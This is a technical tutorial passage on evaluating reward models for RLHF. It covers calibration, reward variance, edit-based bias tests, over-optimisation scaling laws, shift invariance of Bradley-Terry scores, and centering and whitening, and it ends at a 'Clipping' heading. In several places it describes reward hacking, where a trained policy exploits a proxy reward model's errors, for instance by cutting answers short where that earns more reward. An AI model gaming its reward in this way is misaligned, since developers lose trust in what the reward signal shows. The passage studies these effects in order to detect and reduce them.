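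Even when a reward model's accuracy is close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other, the average may hide a weak category. The Llama-based 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2, according to Malik and colleagues, but its category scores range from 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers to 66.3 for checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

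The test labels can be wrong in the same way as the model. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, so a preference model that learned this preference would be more accurate on their held-out choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem with judging a reward model by the policy it produces, since failures in training and testing will be correlated if both rely on human approval. A small test set labelled by experts who check facts guards against this better than a larger set of ordinary labels.

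### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Calibration also depends on the size of the difference, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability. When a calibrated model predicts an 80% preference for a set of pairs, people choose the higher-scored response in 80% of them.

To draw the curve, the developer sorts the held-out pairs by the size of the score gap, divides them into bins, and finds how often annotators chose the higher-scored response in each bin. The result should follow sigmoid(gap). Here are invented results for two models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

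| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted preference | Observed, over-confident model | Observed, under-confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 68% | 62% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 250 | 82% | 73% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 150 | 95% | 88% | 98% |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, summarises such a table with the expected calibration error. This is the average distance between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. It is 5.7 points for the over-confident model and 3.5 for the other. The distances are reliable only if the bins contain enough pairs. In a bin of 300 pairs, the standard error of the observed rate is nearly 3 points, so the 2-point differences in the top row could be chance.

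For the models in the table, dividing the over-confident model's scores by 1.5 and multiplying the under-confident model's by 1.25 makes their predictions match the observations. Rescaling doesn't change accuracy or the result of best-of-n sampling, but it changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward in PPO.

Rescaling the scores by a constant won't correct a curve that follows the prediction up to a gap of 2 and then stays flat at 88%. A curve like this means the model scores some worse responses far above better ones, and the developer should read the pairs where it does so by the largest margin. The most confident mistakes of Anthropic's preference model concerned honesty and occurred on responses written by people. This may be because the model had been trained only on text from language models.

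Bai and colleagues drew this calibration curve for Anthropic's preference models, holding out 35% of the data to get enough pairs. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident. A developer with mixed data should draw a separate curve for each kind of comparison, because in a combined curve over-confidence on one kind can cancel under-confidence on the other.

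A reward model that is well calibrated on old responses may not stay well calibrated as the policy improves. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. One reason is that the scores in such pairs are closer together. The policy will end up writing high-scoring responses, so high-scoring pairs should have a separate calibration curve.

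Calibration on a benchmark with one correct answer differs from calibration to how often human annotators prefer a response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures benchmark calibration for Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench 2. A model that correctly predicts a 75% split among annotators could look under-confident there, because the same response is always counted as correct.

### The spread of scores for one prompt

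Suppose two reward models rank four answers to the egg prompt in the same order. The first gives them 2.0, 1.0, 0 and −1.0, and the second gives them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. They have the same accuracy and would pick the same answer in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, the update for each answer depends on how far its score is from the average for that prompt. For the best answer, this distance is 1.5 with the first model and 0.03 with the second.

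If all of a model's scores were that close together, multiplying them by a constant would help. The problem is harder to fix when scores vary widely between prompts, or between ordinary text and gibberish, but hardly at all among the answers the policy is likely to write. Rescaling the scores to a normal overall range still leaves the useful differences, those among likely answers, small.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses that the policy samples for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such scores. They prove that the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

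(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Under this bound, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but the researchers also tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy called Pythia. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained five reward models with different shares of comparisons between the policy's own responses, and made another by squeezing the stand-in's scores together without changing their order. Four of the six, on a common scale, were:

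| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on responses from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy correlated negatively with true improvement. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Razin and colleagues found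 that accurate models were usually less prone to over-optimisation in longer training.

High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models tested with several policies, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance and the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. The best of the four differed from policy to policy, so the developer has to measure variance with the policy they intend to train. Ten responses to each of a few hundred training prompts are enough for a first look. The developer can also label some pairs of these responses to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own text, where the model in the third row of the table was much less accurate than its 76.2% suggests.

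A reward model's scores should not spread widely across equally good answers. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, includes 102 questions with several such answers, for example "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the range among the correct answers. Suppose red scores 2.1, green 1.9, violet 0.9 and the wrong answer, brown, 0.6. The order is correct, but red leads violet by 1.2, while violet leads brown by only 0.3. A policy trained on these scores would learn to always say "red" more readily than it would learn to avoid wrong answers.

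### Tests with edited pairs

A reward model may reach its accuracy through a shortcut, such as preferring long answers or bullet points. Plotting the average score against length, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does for mathematical answers, is a useful first check. But longer answers may be better, so the plot can't show whether the model is rewarding length or quality. A more direct test is to edit a response so that only the suspected feature changes, then compare the scores.

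*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the ideal as counterfactual invariance: the score should stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure departures from it, *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response with plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone and leaves the rejected response alone. If m is the original score gap and m′ the gap after the edit, the two measures are

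margin change = |m − m′|

preference flip = 1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0

Suppose a bulleted answer scores 2.0 and its rival scores 0.5, but the same words in plain sentences score only 0.3. The margin falls from 1.5 to −0.2, a change of 1.7, and the preference flips. It's best to count flips only among pairs the model ordered correctly before the edit, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes count as flips too. *DynaCF* also assigns a sensitivity of zero to pairs for which it finds no valid edit, so anyone using its average should check how many pairs were edited.

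To test whether a reward model favors flattery, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adds a sycophantic prefix to both chosen and rejected responses with probability 0.3 and measures accuracy again. A model that has learned to reward the prefix will lose accuracy when the prefix appears on the rejected response.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that rewriting one attribute of an answer may change others, so a person should read a sample of the edited answers. The paper also trains reward models on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Such pairs can also be used to test a trained reward model. If the question is about tax law, a bulleted egg recipe shouldn't score much higher than a plain one.

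Small score changes are normal, so the test needs a baseline. Bai and colleagues checked for gender bias with sentences of the form "The CEO was a lady", using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered terms. They compared the score change from swapping terms across genders, such as "mother" and "father", with the change from swapping terms for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". Swaps within a gender changed the score at least as much as swaps across genders, so they found no substantial bias. Edits that change the meaning, like the swapped roles in OpenAI's summaries, also belong in the test, because without them a model that gave every version the same score would pass.

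Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface cues in labelled text, found cues in five of the six categories of RewardBench 2. Apologetic refusals predicted the label in the safety questions with 100% precision, and length and formatting were the main cues for off-topic answers. The analysis did not test whether reward models use these cues, but a model that used them could raise its benchmark score without judging the content.

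### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to every prompt, on seven sets of tasks. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. This fits a result from Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

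Reward model accuracy is much more weakly linked to the policy's performance after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models also did poorly when their training prompts differed from those used for PPO.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Part of their explanation is that accuracy counts every misranking equally. A response generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average for that prompt.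 If the reward model misranks two poor responses but scores both below that average, the policy becomes less likely to produce either, so the mistake does little harm.

Some errors in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more common one had 0.8, and all others had −1. Trained on the true rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When that response was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

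Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation was also below 0.4. Testing on data closer to the intended use may help more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with the policy's results than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy was also a weak predictor for reward models that write out their reasoning, so the problem isn't limited to scalar heads.

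A very inaccurate reward model is still worth rejecting at this stage. To choose among reasonably accurate ones, the developer needs to see what happens when something optimises their scores.

### Behaviour under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised the proxy scores, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

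Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and choosing among 60,000 responses would lower it to 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it still held at 60,000.

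The fall in the gold score means that some of the proxy's errors become more serious as optimisation moves into unusual responses. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but the gold score would keep rising.

Larger proxy reward models and more data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a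 given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

These results measure agreement with another reward model, the gold judge, which labelled each pair without noise and had its own biases, so the exact peaks don't transfer to human preferences. The general pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, predicting win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A reward model that passes the length test can therefore still fail the over-optimisation check.

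Best-of-n is the easier test to run. The developer samples several hundred responses per prompt, finds the one the reward model scores highest among the first 4, 16, 64 and so on, and has people or an independent judge rate those top-scoring responses. The reward model's score always rises with n. If the ratings level off or fall while the score keeps rising, the score at which this starts is roughly where it stops being informative.

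The KL divergence at that point doesn't transfer to PPO, which needed far more KL for the same gain in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was more similar across the two methods, so the reward model's score is a better warning level to use for PPO. PPO policies reached a higher peak gold score, however, so the developer should confirm the level with a short PPO run, saving the policy at intervals and having the same judge compare the saved versions.

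## Why scores are fixed only up to a shift

A warning level for the reward score, like the one just described, holds only for the prompts on which the developer measured it. Two answers to different prompts may both score 1.4 even though one is much worse, because training on comparisons does not determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's.

### The proof

Take any reward model r(x, y) and any function f(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define

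r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The loss depends only on this difference, so both models have the same loss on every pair, and comparisons within prompts cannot distinguish them. The same holds for full rankings. In the Plackett-Luce formula, adding f(x) to each score multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by e^(f(x)), which cancels.

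Suppose f adds 10 to every answer to the egg question and subtracts 3 from every answer to a question about tax. Pairwise accuracy, the calibration curve and the reward variance for a single prompt don't change, so those checks can't reveal the shift.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, states the result formally. It calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences, so comparisons can at best identify the right equivalence class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

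### What sets one prompt's level against another's

The simplest shift is the head's bias, which training on comparisons never changes because its gradients from the two responses cancel.

Some of the head's ordinary weights can also get no gradient from the loss. Their gradient is proportional to h_w − h_l, the difference between the two responses' hidden states. If an entry of the hidden state encodes only the topic of the prompt, it is the same for both responses, so its weight gets no gradient. The weight keeps its random starting value but still contributes to the score. Two reward models that differ only in their random seed can therefore add different constants to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. When the developer trains the whole transformer, the hidden states change too, and a prompt's constant can drift as a side effect of learning something else.

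The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that someone compared. If A scores 1.5 above B and B scores 0.7 above C, then A must score 2.2 above C, even if nobody compared A with C. The comparisons therefore determine the score gap between any two responses joined by a path. If no path joins two responses, the comparisons contain no direct evidence about their gap.

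When the graph is connected, one convention is enough to fix the shift. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), which ranks one finite set of items, requires the scores to sum to zero. Chatbot Arena's graph of 130 language models also needs only one convention. But a preference dataset with 100,000 prompts and two responses to each has 100,000 separate pieces. The comparisons determine the gap between the two scores in each piece but not their overall level, so 100,000 shifts remain open.

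Only the network's shared weights relate these pieces to each other. If the model learns to give lower scores for factual errors, it will probably do so for two error-filled tax answers as well as for error-filled egg answers. Score levels learned this way can be informative, but they depend on how the network generalises.

Sun and colleagues study this situation for networks that take fixed embeddings as input. A typical dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of N log N. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network with enough data still recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. But the proof bounds the average error on pairs like those in the data. If each of those pairs compares responses to the same prompt, and the prompt can be identified from the embedding, a flexible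 network could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without increasing that error.

### What cross-prompt comparisons would add

Comparing answers to two different prompts adds a line between two pieces of the graph. Joining 100,000 pieces takes at least 99,999 such lines. Each line would represent a single noisy vote, so in practice the shared weights would still have to average over many of them.

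Cross-prompt pairs also tend to get fewer wrong labels. Sun and colleagues give a formula for estimating the size of this effect when response quality is normally distributed. At one setting of annotator skill, 67.5% of labels on within-prompt pairs are correct. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does between responses to one prompt, the total variance doubles, and the formula gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

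The calculation assumes that annotators judge both kinds of pair on the same scale, but they may not. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors rated four critiques of the same problem side by side. The paper converts these ratings into comparisons because they are more consistent within one comparison than across the whole dataset.

Labels on single responses are another way to set the levels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models trained on such labels, for toxicity or factual accuracy for example, don't have a free shift. If annotators mark both tax answers as false and both egg answers as true, the labels give direct evidence about all four answers.

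A loss can fix the overall level of the scores even when the data contain no evidence about that level. Sun and colleagues' classifier treats each response separately, so adding a constant to both scores changes its loss. But two terrible answers to one prompt get the same labels as two excellent answers to another.

### Why noisy labels determine the scale

Multiplying the scores is different from shifting them. Doubling the gap of 1.5 between the egg answers raises the predicted preference from 82% to 95%. If 82% of annotators really do choose A, the average loss is lowest at the correct gap:

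| Gap between A and B | Predicted preference for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 68% | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.60 |

The 18% who choose B provide the information about scale. If the data can be separated perfectly, the gaps can grow without limit, so the scale depends on when training stops.

Even a well-determined scale measures quality relative to the noise in the judgments. Sun and colleagues write the preference probability as sigmoid((μ_A − μ_B)/b), where μ_A and μ_B are the underlying values of the responses and b is the noise scale. Training can't separate the values from b, so the reward model learns the values divided by b. If more careful annotators halved the noise, every gap between scores would double for the same responses. A large gap can therefore mean a large difference in quality or a small difference that annotators notice consistently.

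### What one point means

If the model is calibrated, a one-point gap between two responses' scores is one unit of log-odds. The odds that people prefer the higher-scoring response are then e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%.

Elo ratings express the same thing in smaller units. In the usual Elo formula, the probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

where E_A and E_B are the ratings. Setting this equal to the Bradley-Terry probability gives

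E_A − E_B = (400 / ln 10) · (r_A − r_B) ≈ 174 · (r_A − r_B)

Bai and colleagues used this factor of 174 to convert between the scores of Anthropic's preference models and Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' choices.

| Score gap | Odds | Predicted preference | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 87 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 261 |
| 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |
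| 3.0 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 521 |

The unit varies between leaderboards. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) replaces the 10 in the formula with e, so a 400-point lead means a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%.

Elo ratings also need a reference point. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which compares AI systems with people on remote work projects, sets the human baseline at 1,000. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures which objects an agent pursues, assigns zero to the outcome in which the agent reaches none of them. These reference points have a clear meaning because each system or object was part of one connected set of comparisons. A reward model's scores have no common reference point unless the developer sets one.

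To estimate a win rate from score gaps, the developer should convert each gap to a probability before averaging. Suppose a new policy beats an old one by 3 points on one prompt and loses by 1 point on another. The average gap is 1, which would correspond to a 73% win rate. But the predicted probabilities for the two prompts are 95% and 27%, which average to 61%.

### Comparing different reward models

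Scores from two reward models can differ in level, scale, or both. This affects ensembles, which combine the scores of several models so that one model's mistake has less influence. A cautious developer might use the lowest score any model gives. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models have different shifts.

Suppose model 1 gives the egg answers A and B scores of 2.0 and 0.5, while model 2 gives them 5.0 and 6.0. An ensemble that uses the lowest score for each answer ranks A higher, at 2.0 against 0.5. Subtracting 6 from both of model 2's scores leaves its predicted preference unchanged, but the lowest scores become −1.0 for A and 0 for B, so the ensemble now ranks B higher. An ensemble that averaged the scores would rank A higher both times, because shifting one model's scores changes both answers' averages by the same amount. Eisenstein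 and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Reward models can still score answers differently after the shift is removed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. The models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models came from different pretraining runs, their highest-scoring answers out of the same 16 differed more than half the time, for both summaries and helpfulness. A shift can't cause this because it doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest.

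The gaps can also depend on which responses people compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the distribution of responses in the data. Two developers who sampled different responses could therefore get different gaps for the same pair, even with unlimited labels from the same people.

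### Why the shift cancels in the ideal policy

For reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, Rafailov and colleagues derive the policy that would do best if it could take any form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective. For one prompt, the average reward minus the penalty becomes

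β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and every term in Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so this factor cancels. All reward functions in an equivalence class therefore have the same ideal policy.

Multiplying the reward by a constant c does change the policy. It has the same effect as dividing β by c, because e^(cr/β) equals e^(r/(β/c)). Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write the two egg answers. With β at 1, the ideal policy is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to write A as B. If the scores double, the ratio rises to e^3, or about 20, as it would if β fell to 0.5. A value of β that works well with one reward model may therefore be too small or too large for another.

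DPO picks one reward function from each class by writing the reward as β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for a given β and reference policy, each class has exactly one reward function of this form. If adding f(x) to it gave another, the new policy would be π multiplied by e^(f(x)/β). Both policies' probabilities must sum to 1 for each prompt, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

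If the egg answers are the only two possible responses and β is 1, Z is the average of e^2.0 and e^0.5, or 4.52. Subtracting its logarithm, 1.51, turns the scores into 0.49 and −1.01. This fixes their levels, but the levels depend on the reference policy's other answers to the same prompt. We still can't use them to tell whether the egg answers are better than the tax answers.

### Where the shift matters

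The result for the ideal policy assumes that the training code uses the raw score and finds the exact optimum. Real systems often change the score or compare it with a fixed number. The table shows what happens when the developer subtracts 3 from both egg scores. For the last row, a separate safety model scores A at 0 and B at 1.0.

| Use of the score | Original scores: A 2.0, B 0.5 | Shifted scores: A −1.0, B −2.5 |
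|---|---|---|
| Accept answers that score above 0 | Accepts both | Rejects both |
| Give every unfinished answer −2 | Both finished answers score higher | B scores lower than an unfinished answer |
| Clip scores to between −2 and 2 | Gap stays 1.5 | Gap shrinks to 1.0 |
| Take the sigmoid of each score | Gap of 0.26 | Gap of 0.19 |
| Add the sigmoids of the reward and safety scores | A wins, 1.38 to 1.35 | B wins, 0.81 to 0.77 |

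A shift that differs between prompts causes these changes for only some prompts. With a fixed penalty for unfinished answers, the policy might learn to finish its answers on cooking questions but cut them short on tax questions, where doing so earns more reward. Adding the raw reward and safety scores would preserve the order, because A leads by 0.5 before and after the shift. The order reverses only because the sigmoid compresses the reward gap by different amounts at different reward levels.

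Score thresholds are a common problem outside reinforcement learning. A developer might send a question to a larger model if the answer scores below some limit, or block low-scoring answers as unsafe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities for such uses. But a layer that receives only the score must give the same probability to every answer that scores 1.4, whatever the prompt. It can correct the scale and the average level, but not a shift that varies between prompts. The developer needs labels on individual answers to many kinds of prompt, and should check the error rate for each kind.

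When monitoring policies, the average scores of two policies can be compared if both answer the same prompts, because the shifts cancel in the difference. But if one policy averages 1.8 on cooking questions and 0.3 on tax questions, that doesn't show it is worse at tax, since the two sets of prompts may have different shifts.

### Gradient variance

A shift can slow training even if the code uses the raw score. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the algorithm samples an answer and multiplies its score by the direction that makes that answer more likely. Suppose a policy writes A or B with equal probability, and its one parameter is the log-odds of A. The direction is then +0.5 if the algorithm samples A and −0.5 if it samples B.

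| Scores of A and B | Estimate if the policy writes A | Estimate if it writes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 102.0 and 100.5 | 51.0 | −50.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 and −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The average update is the same in all three cases, but adding 100 makes the estimates vary 81 times as much around it. Reaching the same precision would take about 6,600 (81²) times as many samples. Subtracting the average score, as in the last row, removes the variation entirely in this small example.

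PPO subtracts the value function's prediction for the same reason. Once the value function has learned a prompt's level, the shift has little effect, but until then it distorts the updates. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can make different updates for two equivalent reward functions if the value function starts from the same weights in both cases. Initializing the value function as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did, reduces the problem because the value function's predictions then include any bias in the reward model's head from the start. If the shift varies between prompts, the copy may still have to learn the right level at the early tokens.

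Wu and colleagues propose sampling two answers to each prompt and using only the difference between their scores, so a shift in the scores doesn't change the update at all. In their tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred this method's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. The method also drops the value function and updates whole answers instead of single tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the shift.

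## Rescaling scores before reinforcement learning

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the developer has to pick one. Most recipes also change the scale or shape of the scores before using them as rewards. The examples below use four responses with raw scores of 4, 5, 9 and 6. With a single reward model, these methods can create ties but never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, so they can't correct a response that the model ranks too highly. They only change how strongly each difference in score affects the policy's training.

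### Centering

The simplest change subtracts a constant:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − b

Stiennon and colleagues chose b so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' example answers. If the policy averages 0.8 on the same prompts, it scores 0.8 above the human texts, which is easier to interpret than a raw average of 4.0. A fixed penalty for unfinished responses is also easier to interpret when 0 is the average human score.

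One constant can't correct shifts that differ between prompts. Suppose the human answers average 5.0 on cooking questions and 1.4 on tax questions, with equal numbers of each. Then b is 3.2, and the two averages become 1.8 and −1.8. A per-prompt baseline brings both to about zero:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − [r(x, y_1) + … + r(x, y_M)] / M

Here y_1 to y_M are the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an earlier method called contrastive rewards. The reference policy is frozen, so the developer can generate and score its responses before training. Even one reference response cancels the prompt's shift, because both scores contain it. But if that response is unusually good, every reward for the prompt is lower, so averaging the scores of several responses gives a steadier baseline.

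The baseline can also come from the policy's other responses to the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a leave-one-out baseline, which is the average score of the other responses. For the response that scored 9, the other three average 5, so subtracting the baseline gives 4. Subtracting the average of all four gives 3. The leave-one-out result is 4/3 times the other result for every response in the group, so the choice only affects the size of the update.

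Centering by itself probably won't produce a better policy. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtracted a per-prompt reference score on a helpfulness task, PPO did no better than with the raw scores (*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*). This fits the proof that shifts don't change the ideal policy. Centering does make updates less noisy and scores easier to read.

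### Centering during reward model training

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use for their ensembles builds centering into the reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) + η(r_w + r_l)²

The penalty's gradient is 2η(r_w + r_l) for both scores, so it moves them equally in the same direction and doesn't directly affect the gap between them. For the egg answers, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and an η of 0.01 adds 0.06 to the loss. The penalty is zero when the scores reach 0.75 and −0.75, which still differ by 1.5. The formula printed in the paper adds the penalty to a likelihood that training should maximise, so copying that sign will push the sums away from zero.

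Eisenstein and colleagues describe η only as a small positive value. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's open-source training library, recommends 0.01. In TRL, the setting is called `center_rewards_coefficient` and is off by default.

This penalty keeps the average score of each prompt's pair near zero, whether the two responses are both excellent or both terrible. It can therefore erase any information about absolute quality that the network had learned. It also affects the gaps between scores if the developer splits longer rankings into pairs. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, the sums for the three pairs are 1, 0 and −1, so the penalty pulls A down and C up. With more responses per ranking, this pull grows and acts like weight decay on the scores. A developer who trains on rankings could instead penalise the square of each prompt's average score, which doesn't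 affect the gaps.

### Whitening

Whitening subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation s:

r′ = (r − μ) / s

The example scores have a mean of 6 and squared deviations of 4, 1, 9 and 0. These average 3.5, so s is 1.87 and the whitened scores are −1.07, −0.53, 1.60 and 0. PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by n − 1 instead of n, which would make s 2.16 and the top whitened score 1.39. The difference matters only for small sets.

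Ziegler and colleagues whitened their reward model's scores so that they had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. They wanted to keep the scale consistent throughout training, because retraining the reward model could otherwise have changed the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Meta also whitened the reward scores for Llama 2, to stabilise training and balance the scores against the KL penalty.

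The effect of whitening on the strength of the KL penalty depends on the order of operations. If the code whitens the score and then subtracts the penalty, dividing the score by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. If it subtracts the penalty first and whitens the total, it divides both parts by s and their balance doesn't change. Two projects that report the same β may therefore be using penalties of very different strength.

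A single standard deviation s for all prompts combines the variation between prompts with the variation among responses to the same prompt. Suppose the variance is 9 between prompts and 1 among the responses to each prompt. Whitening then divides scores by √10, or about 3.16, which reduces the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt from 1 to 0.32. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline before computing s avoids this problem.

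Whitening with fixed statistics, computed once from the reference policy's responses, only multiplies the rewards by a constant. Running statistics change that constant during training. The standard deviation of the scores, s, often falls as the policy's responses become more alike. If s drops from 2 to 0.5, one point of raw score counts four times as much relative to the KL penalty as it did at the start. This usually happens just when the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

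Statistics from a single batch are also sensitive to outliers. If the score of 9 were 90, the whitened scores would be −0.60, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.55. The difference between the responses that scored 4 and 6 would shrink from 1.07 to 0.05.

Another way to handle an unknown scale is to adjust β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different KL divergences. After each batch, they updated β as follows:

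e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The penalty coefficient β increases when the policy is farther from the reference policy than the target allows, and decreases when it is closer. β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. If a new reward model's scores are twice as large, β will eventually rise to compensate, but the policy may overshoot the target in the meantime.

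### Clipping

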